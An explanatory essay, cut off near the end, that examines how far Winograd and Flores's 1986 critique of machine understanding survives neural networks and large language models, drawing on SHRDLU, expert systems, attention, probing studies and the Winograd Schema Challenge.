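# Does Winograd and Flores's critique of AI survive neural networks and large language models?

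## What did Winograd and Flores argue, and about what kind of AI?

In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), the American computer scientist Terry Winograd and the former Chilean government minister Fernando Flores argued that computers cannot understand language, and that engineers should build tools to support human conversation instead of machines to imitate it. They were writing about symbolic AI, also called "good old-fashioned AI", which consists of programs made of symbols and rules that people write by hand. Most AI in 2026 uses neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted by training on data. Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to answer and act as users want. They converse fluently about almost anything, and readers of the book disagree about how much of its argument still holds.

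Winograd earned his doctorate in 1970 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in the laboratory of Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. Flores ran the ministries of economics and finance under President Salvador Allende in the early 1970s, and spent three years in prison after the coup against Allende. Winograd told Vendelø (2002), in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd*, that the new government would release Flores only if he had a job waiting abroad. Two Stanford University professors found him one in Winograd's department. Winograd and Flores started talking about philosophy of science and decided to write a paper, which grew into the book.

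### A program that talked about blocks

Winograd had made his name with SHRDLU, a program he wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970. Its user typed English sentences about a tabletop of coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. The tabletop existed only as data and as a picture on a screen; Winograd never connected a real robot arm. *SHRDLU the Robot* reproduces a demonstration, with a commentary, in which the user asks: "Does the shortest thing the tallest pyramid's support supports support anything green?" The program took under twenty seconds, less time than the commentator needed, to answer yes, the green pyramid.

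To answer, the program had to start with the innermost phrase and find the tallest pyramid. It then had to find the object beneath the pyramid, identify the shortest thing resting on that object, and check whether that thing had something green on top. *Winograd's SHRDLU* lists among the program's components a deduction system called Planner, which drew conclusions from facts and rules about the blocks. Winograd (1973) noted in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* that most earlier language programs had dealt with a single component, such as sentence structure. SHRDLU handled grammar, meaning and inference together, and it outclassed the other programs of its day.

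Soon afterwards the user began a question with "Does a steeple", and SHRDLU interrupted to report that it did not recognise the last word. The user could fix this by defining a steeple as a particular stack of blocks, because the definition used words already in the dictionary. But nobody could have explained to SHRDLU what a church steeple is for, because the program had only shapes, colours, sizes, positions and a crude notion of ownership, all supplied by Winograd. Its description of its world was complete only because he had made that world small enough to write down. To extend the method to a hospital or a law court, someone would have had to write down everything about the place that bears on what people say there.

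### The rationalistic tradition

Other researchers were attempting just that. By the mid-1980s much of the field's money and hope had gone into expert systems, programs that store facts and "if … then" rules gathered from specialists. Winograd described them in his 1991 essay *Thinking Machines: Can There Be? Are We?*, reprinted in *Mind <> Computer* (Gams, Paprzycki and Wu, 1995). One textbook example is the rule that if the sulfate ion test is positive, the spilled material is sulfuric acid. The most ambitious project, Douglas Lenat's Cyc, aimed to encode the world's knowledge "down to some level of detail", starting with about 400 encyclopedia articles. The theory came from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose "physical symbol system hypothesis" holds that a device that manipulates symbols by rules has everything general intelligence requires, and that no other kind of device does.

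Winograd and Flores called the outlook behind this work the rationalistic tradition. Its core view is that thinking is formal reasoning over explicit representations of the world, meaning structures inside a system that stand for something outside it. In *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025), the philosopher B. Scot Rousse lists two companion assumptions, that to act is to choose among definite alternatives and that to communicate is to transmit information. Winograd and Flores dated their text December 21, 1984, before neural networks became popular again, so nearly all their examples are hand-written programs, though a few passages deal with machines that learn.

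### What the authors took from philosophy and biology

Their first source is the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. On his account, a person driving a nail relies on familiarity with hammering rather than a mental description of the hammer, and doesn't notice the hammer until something goes wrong, such as the head working loose. Winograd and Flores call such an interruption a breakdown. Heidegger held that people form explicit representations of things only during breakdowns, as Claire O'Malley (1988) explains in *Book Reviews*, her assessment of the book for the journal *Knowledge Engineering Review*. If he is right, AI researchers had mistaken the exceptional state of mind, in which people use explicit representations, for the normal one.

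The rest of the time, people don't notice the background, the unstated practices and assumptions they rely on to understand words and situations. Hans-Georg Gadamer, a later German philosopher, called these assumptions prejudices, but he didn't mean the word as a criticism. A person without any prejudices would have no starting point for interpreting anything.

Winograd and Flores take the idea of structural coupling from the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, who used the term for how a living system and its surroundings change each other through a history of interaction. Events outside an animal trigger changes in its nervous system, but Maturana held that those changes do not represent the events. The animal fits its surroundings because of the history they share. Winograd and Flores apply this idea to language. They argue that two speakers need enough coupling that breakdowns are rare,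 and that both must stay ready to talk things through when one occurs, but that they do not need matching inner descriptions of the world.

That readiness is already a kind of commitment. Here Winograd and Flores draw on the theory of speech acts that the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed. An employer who tells an applicant "You're hired" is creating a job by saying so, not describing one. Searle extended the point to asking and agreeing, and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas extended it to statements of fact, which have force because the speaker vouches for them. A commitment, in this sense, is something a speaker takes on by promising, requesting or asserting, and that others can hold the speaker to.

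### The argument

Put in order, the case against machine understanding has three premises.

1. Understanding language depends on a background that nobody can spell out in full.
2. A program works only with what its designers have represented explicitly.
3. To use language is to enter into commitments toward other people, and a machine cannot do that.

The premises about background and representation together imply that a program always lacks part of what understanding requires, and so cannot understand. The premise about commitment leads to the same conclusion without them.

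"Our implicit beliefs and assumptions cannot all be made explicit," Winograd and Flores write in discussing background. They reason that people examine their beliefs from within a framework those same beliefs provide. O'Malley found it unclear whether they meant this as a logical point or a practical difficulty. The difference matters because if the difficulty is practical, adding more rules will reduce it, and Lenat's project was a reasonable bet.

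An example in Winograd's essay favours the logical reading. A doctor asks a nurse, "Is the patient eating?" Before an examination, this means "at this moment". With an anorexic patient it means something like "enough, over the past day", and after surgery it may mean "by mouth at all". The nurse usually answers the right question without noticing the ambiguity. An expert system needs a term such as "Eating" to have one fixed meaning, or its rules give unpredictable results. A programmer can split the term in two, or add a rule for which sense applies in which context. But the new terms and the new rule also need interpreting, and nothing in the program settles how, so each repair calls for another.

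This regress shows that no set of rules can fix its own interpretation, but not quite that every program built on such rules must fail to understand. Winograd and Flores themselves hold that people never share their whole background, yet can converse as long as breakdowns stay rare. A program with a large part of that background might meet the same standard. Ruling this out requires showing that what the rules omit keeps coming up in ordinary talk, which only experience with actual programs can establish.

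In 1986, the premise about representation came close to describing how people actually built AI. In O'Malley's summary, a computer operates with a background only to the extent that someone has articulated it and put it into the program, and that articulation is never finished. A change in engineering method could also overturn this premise more easily than the others.

The argument about commitment is different, because nothing in that premise depends on how a program works inside. Winograd approaches commitment in the essay by comparing expert systems to bureaucracy. A clerk says "I just follow the rules", and the operator of an expert system says "That's what the knowledge base says." The person who wrote the rule could not foresee the case, and the person applying it cannot vouch for how the rule came about. "The result belongs to no one," Winograd writes. This is a good description of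 how responsibility is lost among the people around a machine. It is a weaker argument that the machine itself cannot take responsibility, since it assumes from the start that only people could.

This critique doesn't assume that minds are more than physical. In the essay, Winograd says that whether AI is "inherently impossible" or just "fiendishly difficult" depends on what one means by a machine. If any physical device counts, and brains are physical devices, then intelligent machines already exist. If a machine is a system that manipulates symbols by rules, he sees reason for strong scepticism. He told Vendelø in 2000 that he took thinking to be "purely a mechanical process" and knew of no ultimate limit on artificial intelligence. But he rejected the idea that thinking of a dog means activating something like a computer's symbol for "dog".

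### A prediction and a claim of principle

Winograd and Flores predicted that programs of this kind would fail outside narrow domains. They also claimed that, in principle, even a program that succeeded would not understand. Later readers disagree about the book largely because some judge it by the prediction and others by the claim about understanding.

Winograd and Flores made a testable prediction that a system that imitates human abilities in a limited way will produce "apparently irregular and incomprehensible breakdowns". O'Malley reports that they saw little future for natural language understanding or machine translation. Winograd's main example in the essay is CADUCEUS, a program for medical diagnosis with 500 disease profiles and 6,500 rules relating symptoms to one another. After fifteen years of development it was not on the market, and by one report it gave the correct diagnosis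 in only 75 per cent of carefully selected test cases. Its medical expert believed that another 50 diseases would make it workable. ACM, the computing society, describes AI in 1986 as having thirty years of work behind it "without many demonstrable results". The prediction therefore did well for hand-written programs. Whether it also applies to programs built in other ways depends on how much it relies on the premise about representation.

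No benchmark can test the claim of principle in the same way. Winograd distinguished performance from understanding when he discussed dictation software with Vendelø. When he was a student, researchers argued heatedly over whether a computer needed full logical understanding to recognise speech. By 2000, programs using statistics and a great deal of processing power reached accuracies of up to 90 per cent. Winograd accepted that they did the job "pretty well" but denied that they had any logical understanding of the speech. He expected the same of other tasks that AI's founders had regarded as proofs of deep intelligence, most obviously chess.

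The book's introduction complicates the principle by listing "Can computers understand language?" among the questions Winograd and Flores want "not so much to solve" as "to dissolve". They thought the question came out of the rationalistic tradition and would no longer seem pressing to anyone who gave up that tradition. Yet their argument about commitment implies a definite answer, which most readers have taken to be no.

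The two standards have led to different kinds of praise. In the introduction to their 1995 issue, Gams and colleagues concluded from AI's record that Winograd had been right and the attacks on him unjustified. In 2025, Rousse granted that AI had moved from rules to neural networks but argued that the need for the book's kind of questioning had only grown. A reader could cite a fluent chatbot against Gams and colleagues' conclusion, but Rousse could accept everything the chatbot does and keep his view.

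### How AI researchers received the book

The book quickly drew responses from AI researchers. Stefik and Bobrow reviewed it for the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in *T. Winograd and F. Flores, Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1987). Bobrow, like Winograd, came from the MIT laboratory. William Clancey, at Stanford, subtitled his *Review of Winograd and Flores' understanding computers and cognition* (1986) "a favorable interpretation". The technology writer John Markoff later called Winograd "the first high-profile deserter from the world of AI", as quoted in the strategy+business article *Siri Who Is Terry Winograd*.

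O'Malley found the ideas stimulating but the book "ultimately disappointing", partly because she thought Winograd and Flores's office software, the Coordinator, was open to their own criticisms. Her main philosophical objection was that they had caricatured AI research on language "to the extent of creating a straw man" by attributing to it a naive theory in which sentences are true by matching the world piece by piece. She wrote that few people would deny that language needs a shared background, but that it also has to refer to the world at some point and in some way, and that one can believe this without holding the naive theory.

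In 1987, Winograd and Flores published a reply to reviewers of their book in *Artificial Intelligence*. According to *On understanding computers and cognition*, an online annotation of that reply, they held that how listeners understand language depends on what they bring to it, and that this explained why the reviewers read the book so differently. They conceded that nobody can define the rationalistic tradition precisely, but added that it "would be foolish to ignore the power of this particular tradition".

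The concession means O'Malley is partly right, because it is hard to check whether anyone holds a view that its critics will not define precisely. But the straw-man charge is weak on the narrower question of whether AI researchers believed that intelligence consists of rules operating on symbols. Newell and Simon had said so in print, and Lenat was planning to hire people to type in the knowledge.

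## Does learning from data escape the argument about representation?

Engineers write a large language model's training program and choose its training text, but they don't enter what it can tell users about hospitals or food, or record what any word means. This appears to overturn Winograd and Flores's premise that a program works only with what its designers have represented explicitly. How much of their argument fails without that premise depends on what a network acquires in training.

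### How a network learns to use words

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them so that tokens with similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. The vector for "soup", for example, ends up closer to the vector for "bread" than to the one for "invoice".

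A single fixed vector per word would repeat the trouble Winograd found with "Eating", which means one thing after surgery and another in the treatment of anorexia. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, avoid this with a step called attention, which adjusts each token's vector according to the tokens around it. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, a reading of machine learning through Heidegger, gives the standard formula:

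Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The network multiplies each token's vector by each of three tables of weights to get a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked for all the tokens. To update a token, the network compares its query with each key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results to get a score. It divides each score by the square root of dₖ, the number of entries in a key, to stop the scores growing too large. Softmax then turns the scores into shares that add to 1. The network averages the values, weighted by those shares, and adds the result to the token's old vector.

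Suppose a message is reduced to three words, "surgery", "patient" and "eating", and each key has four numbers. The query for "eating" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for "surgery", (1, 1, 0, 0) for "patient" and (1, −1, 0, 0) for "eating". The scores are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Suppose each value has two entries, and the first happens to go with the sense "by mouth at all" and the second with "enough over the past day". If the values are (1, 0) for "surgery", (0, 0) for "patient" and (0.5, 0.5) for "eating", the result is about (0.71, 0.05). If "anorexia", which has the same key but the value (0, 1), replaces "surgery", the result becomes (0.05, 0.71). The formula is the same in both cases and contains no rule about eating. In a real model the vectors have thousands of entries, most with no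 meaning anyone can name, and the network repeats the step through many layers.

Training sets the network's weights. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes an error called the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1.61 if p was 0.2, and 0.69 if p was 0.5. For each weight, the program calculates the slope of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If a weight is 0.80, the slope is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the new weight is 0.80 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75. After an enormous number of such steps, the weights reflect how people use words. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers.

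Designers still decide a good deal, including the network's structure, the data, the quantity to minimise and the instructions to the raters, but none of these explicitly represents what patients or meals are. The premise about representation is therefore wrong about where a language model's knowledge comes from.

### What Winograd said about learning machines

Winograd's essay *Thinking Machines* briefly discusses connectionism, as neural network research was then called. He presented a version of the essay at a Stanford conference in April 1987. Two of his complaints about expert systems were that they are blind to distinctions their designers left out, and that they work only in narrow domains where common sense hardly matters. These problems, he wrote, "need not apply to a system that has developed through situated experience".

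He placed connectionism among the "brash unproved hypotheses" and thought its detailed models rested on a simple idea of representation, close to that of older AI. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who were right in a way, since a particle accelerator can turn lead into gold, but had no idea how far they were from doing it. So he left open the possibility that learning could work in principle, but rejected the belief that enough parallel computing would produce intelligence by itself.

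Today's training only partly meets his condition of situated experience. A nurse learns what "eating" means by looking after patients and working with colleagues who correct her. A language model learns from text about many such situations without having been in any of them. In structural coupling, as Maturana uses the term, a system and its environment change each other, but in the main phase of training only the network changes. The later phase comes closer, because people respond to the model's answers and their responses change the model.

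Winograd did not extend the exemption to what he called gaps of anticipation. He imagined a power plant that fails because nobody wrote a rule for a particular fault occurring during a test of the emergency system while the backup was out of order. A network doesn't need a rule for each case, but it still has a gap where its training data lacks examples, because its designers have not foreseen how it will behave in circumstances unlike that data.

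Winograd's comparison of AI with bureaucracy fits a learned system less well than a rule-based one. He took from the sociologist Max Weber the idea that bureaucracies gain speed and predictability by replacing judgment with explicit rules. He took from James March and Herbert Simon the point that this makes them rigid, and found it ironic that Simon saw this weakness in organisations but not in AI. A language model has no such rule book. It copes with phrasing that would have stopped SHRDLU, and one of its characteristic faults is giving different answers to the same question when the wording changes. *The AI We Deserve*, a commentary on a Stanford discussion in which Winograd took part, quotes his comparison as a criticism of mid-twentieth-century AI, and discusses corporate control when it turns to present systems.

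His point about responsibility carries over better to language models. A clerk can at least show the rule behind a decision, but a person who acts on a language model's answer cannot point to any written rule that produced it, and the people who chose the training data could not have foreseen the question.

### Does learning vindicate the book or overtake it?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart made an early case for vindication. In *Making a Mind versus Modelling the Brain* (1988), which Gams and colleagues reprinted alongside Winograd's essay, they described two research programmes that had competed since the 1950s. Newell and Simon tried to represent the world in symbols. Frank Rosenblatt, who built a learning device called the perceptron, thought intelligent behaviour would be too hard to specify in advance. He proposed building systems that could learn an ability before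 anyone knew what logical structure it required.

By 1970 the symbolic camp controlled the funding and the journals. In 1988 the Dreyfuses argued that Rosenblatt's approach had become a serious option again because symbolic AI had made little progress on common sense. They thought neural networks might even show that Heidegger was right, and that people act intelligently in the world without having a theory of it. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) described his own attack on symbolic AI as "a view of a bygone period of history".

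The success of neural networks since then strengthens this reading, because it counts against Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a neural network runs on a digital computer, which manipulates symbols by rules. But those symbols encode weights and vectors, not patients and meals, so defending the hypothesis this way means giving up what had made it a guide to building AI.

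The same success can also count against the book, because a network can learn things that nobody has spelled out for it. Children also acquire the background without having it spelled out. The Dreyfuses suggested that a child's common sense about liquids and solids comes from years of playing with them, which gives the child skills rather than a theory. If practice can give a child a background that nobody can state, our inability to state it is no reason to think that training can't give it to a network.

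Learning from data removes one reason for the book's conclusion but doesn't prove the opposite. People seldom write down what everyone takes for granted, so text may leave out the same things the rule-writers did. But people also reveal assumptions they never state. A writer who has never said that water runs downhill still describes floods in cellars, not attics. How much of the background a network can recover from such clues has to be tested, and the book's argument from representation can't settle it in advance.

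The Dreyfuses also doubted that networks would generalise as people do. After 2, 4, 8, the next number may be 16, if each number doubles, or 14, if the gaps grow by two. People who choose 16 share a sense of what is simple. A network that produces 14 has also generalised, but in a different way. Its designers can structure it to exclude such answers, but it then depends on their judgement of what is sensible, which won't help it in a context they did not plan for. The Dreyfuses concluded that a network might need human needs and emotions, and a body that can be injured, before it would generalise as people do. They allowed that neural networks might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail".

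Language models have made much of this out of date. Their designers do not specify a class of acceptable answers for each context, yet the models respond appropriately on a vast range of subjects. This is probably because their training text was written by people who have bodies and needs, and whose sense of what is relevant shaped what they wrote. The Dreyfuses' doubt still applies to cases with little precedent in that text. In those cases, a network may group things differently from how people would, and its users may not notice until it makes a mistake.

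### Shakeri's argument that the old assumptions have returned

Shakeri grants that deep learning escaped the limits of explicit rules, and that attention appears to pick out relevant context without an endless supply of further rules. But Shakeri argues that deep learning rests on a new assumption, "optimization as ontology". In a transformer, anything relevant to a word has to be represented as a numerical relation between vectors, and any kind of success as a lower loss. On Shakeri's account, AI has moved from logic to geometry but still belongs to what Heidegger called *Ge-stell*, or enframing, the outlook that treats everything as a resource to put in order.

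Shakeri uses softmax as a central piece of evidence. Because the shares must add up to 1, one token can gain influence only if others lose it. In the example above, "surgery" received 0.67, leaving 0.33 for everything else. Shakeri infers that every kind of significance must fit on one scale, and that whatever cannot be compared is left out. Shakeri also distinguishes uncertainty from ambiguity, arguing that a model can put 60 per cent on one interpretation and 40 per cent on another but cannot recognise that some situations call for a commitment instead of a probability.

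Shakeri offers these parallels as an interpretation and does not claim that softmax is one of Heidegger's structures, but some of the mathematics gives the interpretation less support than it needs. Shakeri notes that a model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average of two possibilities, even if that average never occurs. If half the patients on a ward eat at eight in the morning and half at six in the evening, such a model predicts one in the afternoon. Language models instead minimise cross-entropy. If the next word is "yes" in 60 per cent of similar contexts and "no" in 40 per cent, the expected loss is lowest when the model assigns exactly those probabilities, so it keeps both answers. Shakeri replies that cross-entropy can drive large models to extreme confidence in ambiguous cases. That does happen when a network fits its training examples too closely, but cross-entropy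 does not reward false confidence on new text.

Another objection is that brains may also work by minimising prediction error. Shakeri answers that an animal does so as a creature that can die, whereas a network has nothing at stake beyond the loss itself. If that answer is right, people differ from machines in having something at stake, and the geometry of vectors explains little of the difference. The argument then depends more on the book's premise about commitment than on its premise about representation.

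### Do trained networks contain representations?

A network might still form representations that nobody gave it. An early test was Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 network, which he trained on family relationships without supplying the features people would use, such as generation and nationality. The Dreyfuses reported that some of its nodes came to roughly match those features, but most had no meaning anyone could name. From some random starting points, the network seemed to learn the relationships with no obvious use of such features.

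They added that an analyst can always describe a node as a feature detector, by listing the inputs that activate it and inventing a name for the list. But if one more training example changes the list, the name never referred to a lasting feature of the domain. Winograd and Flores couldn't have called this a defect particular to networks, because on Maturana's account the nervous system doesn't contain representations either.

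Later researchers found a stronger test than naming nodes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. They then trained a probe, a much smaller network, to read the contents of each square from the transformer's internal activity. The probe got fewer than 2 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter when they used an untrained transformer. When they altered the activity to correspond to a board with one disc changed, the transformer's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it was using a record of the board that no designer had put there.

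Other networks seem to lack a model of the whole. Shakeri cites a 2024 analysis by Kamb and Ganguli, who found that some diffusion models generate an image by assembling small patches that fit their neighbours. This explains why they sometimes produce trousers with three legs. When the models also had attention, their images still matched the patchwork prediction closely, with a median r² of about 0.77. Shakeri concludes that such a machine has no world in which trousers could matter. The figure supports a weaker conclusion, because about a quarter of the variation remains unexplained, and Shakeri accepts that attention forms coherent objects from the patches.

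### Accidental representation

The book contains an objection that applies to all findings of this sort. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, revive its discussion of "accidental representation", which concerns display hacks, programs that produced regular patterns on a screen when someone treated the contents of a computer's memory as coordinates. One drew figures containing circles, although the concept of a circle had played no part in its design. The description "drawing a circle" is given "by some observer after the fact, rather than by its designer". Notes on the book from the University of Warwick attribute a similar idea to Maturana, who held that objects and properties belong to the distinctions an observer makes and do not exist in the biological mechanism.

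Bishop and Nasuto argue this point using a logic gate that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true", but OR if 0 volts means "true", because the output is then true whenever at least one input is. The circuit itself doesn't determine which function it computes. In the same way, someone could connect a chess program to a strip of coloured lamps, so that each piece on the board set the colour of a lamp. Whether the program was playing chess or running a light show would depend on what people were using it for.

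The Othello record differs from the circle because the transformer's predictions depended on the internal pattern, and Li's team could say beforehand what altering it would do. Nothing in the display hack depends on there being a circle, so the program runs the same whether or not anyone describes it in terms of one. Researchers still had to choose categories to describe the transformer's pattern, but which categories worked depended on the network. The simplest kind of probe did badly when Li's team asked whether each square was black or white. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that it worked well if they asked whether the square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

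Bishop and Nasuto accept that the more complex a logical system is, the fewer consistent interpretations it permits. They also discuss the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski's proposal that natural selection fixes what an evolved mechanism computes. One could argue similarly that training fixes what a network computes. They answer that selection favours a mechanism for its effects and never singles out one description of it. This leaves them with the smaller but sound point that the Othello network would do just as well for a game with the same structure and different pieces, and only people's use of its output connects it with discs on a board.

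A trained network can therefore contain representations in the sense that engineers need, which is structures that track something and guide what the network does. Whether these structures mean anything to the network itself is a separate question. Bishop and Nasuto, whose main subject is consciousness, answer that states have significance only for a living system that maintains itself through its own metabolism. On their view, it doesn't matter whether people or training supplied the representations, because neither SHRDLU nor a language model is such a system.

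Bishop and Nasuto apply their argument even to living cells. Nasuto and others grew a network of rat neurons on an array of electrodes and used it to steer a mobile robot. Bishop and Nasuto report that the network showed no evidence of understanding or agency, which they attribute to the lack of a whole organism's metabolism. But the network also lacked a rat's upbringing and most of a brain's structure, and the experiment does not show which of these absences explains the result.

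## Does fluent conversation refute the claim that machines cannot understand language?

Winograd and Flores argue that machines cannot understand language because nobody can fully spell out the background. Language models converse well even though nobody has spelled out the background for them, which weakens Winograd and Flores's conclusion more than their premise.

### Water in the refrigerator

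The book's example is a conversation, which the writer David Chapman quotes in *purpose of meaning*, on Meaningness. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first can't see any and asks where it is. The other replies, "In the cells of the eggplant."

The reply is chemically correct but doesn't help someone who wants a drink. Chapman points out that it could be a good answer in other situations. In a biochemistry laboratory, it might serve as a warning to a colleague not to store a reagent that moisture ruins. It might also save two people lost in the desert who find an eggplant growing in an abandoned refrigerator. The right answer depends on what the asker is trying to do, which isn't part of the question.

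Splitting "water" into a drinking sense and a chemical sense, as a programmer might split "Eating", doesn't solve the problem. In another of Chapman's versions, the person who said yes had lemonade in mind. Lemonade isn't water in either sense, but it may be what a thirsty person needs. Winograd and Flores made a similar point about managers, in a passage quoted in O'Malley's *Book Reviews*. They thought the difficulty lies less in choosing among options than in "how the alternatives relevant to a given context come into being".

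John McCarthy, one of the founders of symbolic AI, especially liked the refrigerator question. In *Winograd's vagueness* (1986), he wrote that he would have defended the "rationalistic orientation" if Winograd had "bothered to present some of the attack". He added that such a defence would have to admit that some of the book's examples were problems for existing formal methods. He thought they required more elaborate non-monotonic reasoning, in which a program draws a conclusion by default and withdraws it on learning of an exception. Such a program could assume that "water" means something to drink until it learned about the reagent. But someone would have to write down the defaults and exceptions, and Chapman thinks there are too many relevant circumstances to list.

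Language models can fit an answer to a purpose without a rule for each purpose. If a thirsty user says that the refrigerator holds only an eggplant, a current model will normally answer that there is nothing to drink, and if the user mentions the reagent, it will bring up moisture. This is still weak evidence that the model has the background, because the example has been in print for forty years and the model may have learned from commentaries like Chapman's. The user has also supplied the circumstances that matter. In a kitchen, the second person would have had to notice the empty glass in the first person's hand. A better test would use unfamiliar sentences and leave the model to work out which facts are relevant.

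### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such a test in 2011 and named it after an example that Winograd had published in 1972. In the example, city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. Changing the verb changes which group "they" refers to, and grammar doesn't show which one is meant. Winograd (1973) gave a similar case, in which Sam and Bill want to take the girls to the movies but "they" have no money. Readers know that the person who invites usually pays, so they take "they" to mean Sam and Bill.

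Levesque developed the design with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by one word, which changes what a pronoun refers to. MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language* reports that the set has 273 questions and gives the example of a trophy that doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large. If "large" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. A program that always chooses the first object gets one sentence in each pair right, so it scores 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The designers also tried to make the questions "Google-proof", so that a program couldn't find the answers by searching for words that often occur together.

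Solving even one of these schemas with explicit knowledge takes a lot of work. Bennett's *Semantic Analysis of Winograd Schema No. 1* concluded that the councilmen example required detailed common-sense knowledge, special inference mechanisms and a rich ontology (a formal catalogue of the kinds of things there are). The winning program in a 2016 competition scored 58 per cent.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2024) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge (Abstract Reprint)* that by 2019 several systems built on language models had scored above 90 per cent on Winograd schemas after extra training on similar problems. OpenAI's GPT-3 reached nearly 90 per cent in 2020. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reported in *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (Quanta Magazine) that by late 2021 the best models scored about 97 per cent on one widely used set of schemas, roughly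 the same as people.

This history supports the book's premise about background. Attempts to write the background down ran into trouble with a single sentence, and the systems that succeeded learned from text that did not spell it out. But the history also counts against the inference that machines will therefore fail. Machines now do well at a task that researchers chose because it seemed to require the unstated background.

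### Three lessons from the test's defeat

Mitchell doubts that the models used any such background. Her example is a sentence in which a sports car passed a mail truck because "it" was going faster, paired with a version that says "slower." A model that has learned to associate sports cars with "fast" and mail trucks with "slow" gets both versions right without any knowledge of overtaking. Pairing the sentences doesn't prevent this, because each version contains an association that leads to the right answer.

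In 2019, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to remove such shortcuts with WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 sentences. They paid people online to write the sentences and used a program to discard the easy ones. Leading models fell to between 59.4 and 79.1 per cent, MIT Technology Review reported, while people scored 94 per cent. Within about two years, larger models with additional training scored close to 90 per cent. Mitchell notes that the filter had left some sentences without their partners. When another team used only complete pairs and required both answers to be right, models did much worse than people. Guessing gets 50 per cent on single sentences but only 25 per cent on pairs, so part of a high single-sentence score can be luck.

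Mitchell concludes that high scores often don't show whether a system understands, and that understanding language requires an understanding of the world that text alone cannot give. She would start by testing machines on what infants grasp about space, time and objects. Researchers use surrogate tasks to test for intelligence because they can't measure it directly. Kocijan's team, which included Davis and Morgenstern, concluded that such a task is informative only if nothing can do it without the ability it is meant to test.

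The philosopher Jacob Browning and the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun go further in *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023). They argue that working out what a pronoun refers to only seemed to require common sense because researchers had accepted symbolic AI's view of how language relates to knowledge. Without that view, they conclude, the Winograd Schema Challenge measures linguistic competence, and no other test conducted in language is likely to reveal much about common sense either.

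Winograd and Flores couldn't accept this defense of the claim that machines lack common sense, because they held that understanding language itself depends on the background. If a system can tell whether "they" refers to the councilmen or the demonstrators through linguistic competence alone, a good deal of language works without the background, or at least without the kind that Browning and LeCun say the models lack.

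Mitchell's explanation is easier to check, because researchers can remove a suspected shortcut and see whether the model still succeeds. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a test in which an early language model, BERT, did nearly as well as people at judging which statement fitted an argument. Words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When researchers changed the questions to remove these clues, BERT did little better than guessing, which is strong evidence that it had relied on a shortcut. The suggestion that some undiscovered shortcut might explain any future success is much weaker, because no score could count against it. Mitchell and Krakauer themselves ask whether it would still make sense to call correlations "spurious" if they produced abilities equivalent to human understanding.

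### What the book's prediction got wrong

Pronouns are a small part of what people do with language, so paid work is a broader test of the prediction that programs would fail outside narrow domains. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own, on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. In October 2025 the best agent's work was at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent.

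Winograd and Flores underestimated what machines would be able to do with language. Machine translation and natural language understanding, which they had largely dismissed, are now everyday products. A single model can translate a letter, explain a joke and correct a program without anyone first defining a domain for it.

A defender can reply that Winograd and Flores made their prediction about hand-written programs, which did fail. That is a fair defense of their forecast, but it also means that the record of expert systems can't be used to predict that language models will fail.

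Their phrase "irregular and incomprehensible breakdowns" has held up better. Even the best agent falls short of the professional standard on more than half of the projects. Winograd and Flores worried about whether people could predict such failures, and the percentage doesn't measure whether a client could have guessed which projects would go wrong. A program that failed more often, but always at the same recognisable kind of task, would be easier to work with.

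### The case that language models have overtaken the critique

McCarthy disagreed with the book by name, but he wrote decades before language models. People who now argue that machines understand usually argue against someone else. The journalist Robert Wright, for example, argues in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* against John Searle, whose theory of speech acts Winograd and Flores had used.

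In 1980 Searle imagined himself in a locked room with a rulebook for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside believe someone in the room understands Chinese, but Searle doesn't know what any of the symbols mean. He concluded that computer programs have "only a syntax but no semantics". Wright considers the argument "fatally undermined". He points out that a language model places words according to their meanings, so that "shoe" is nearer to "boot" than to "tree", and that nothing in Searle's room corresponds to this. Models that process images can also recognise an apple through a phone's camera, which connects the word to the fruit.

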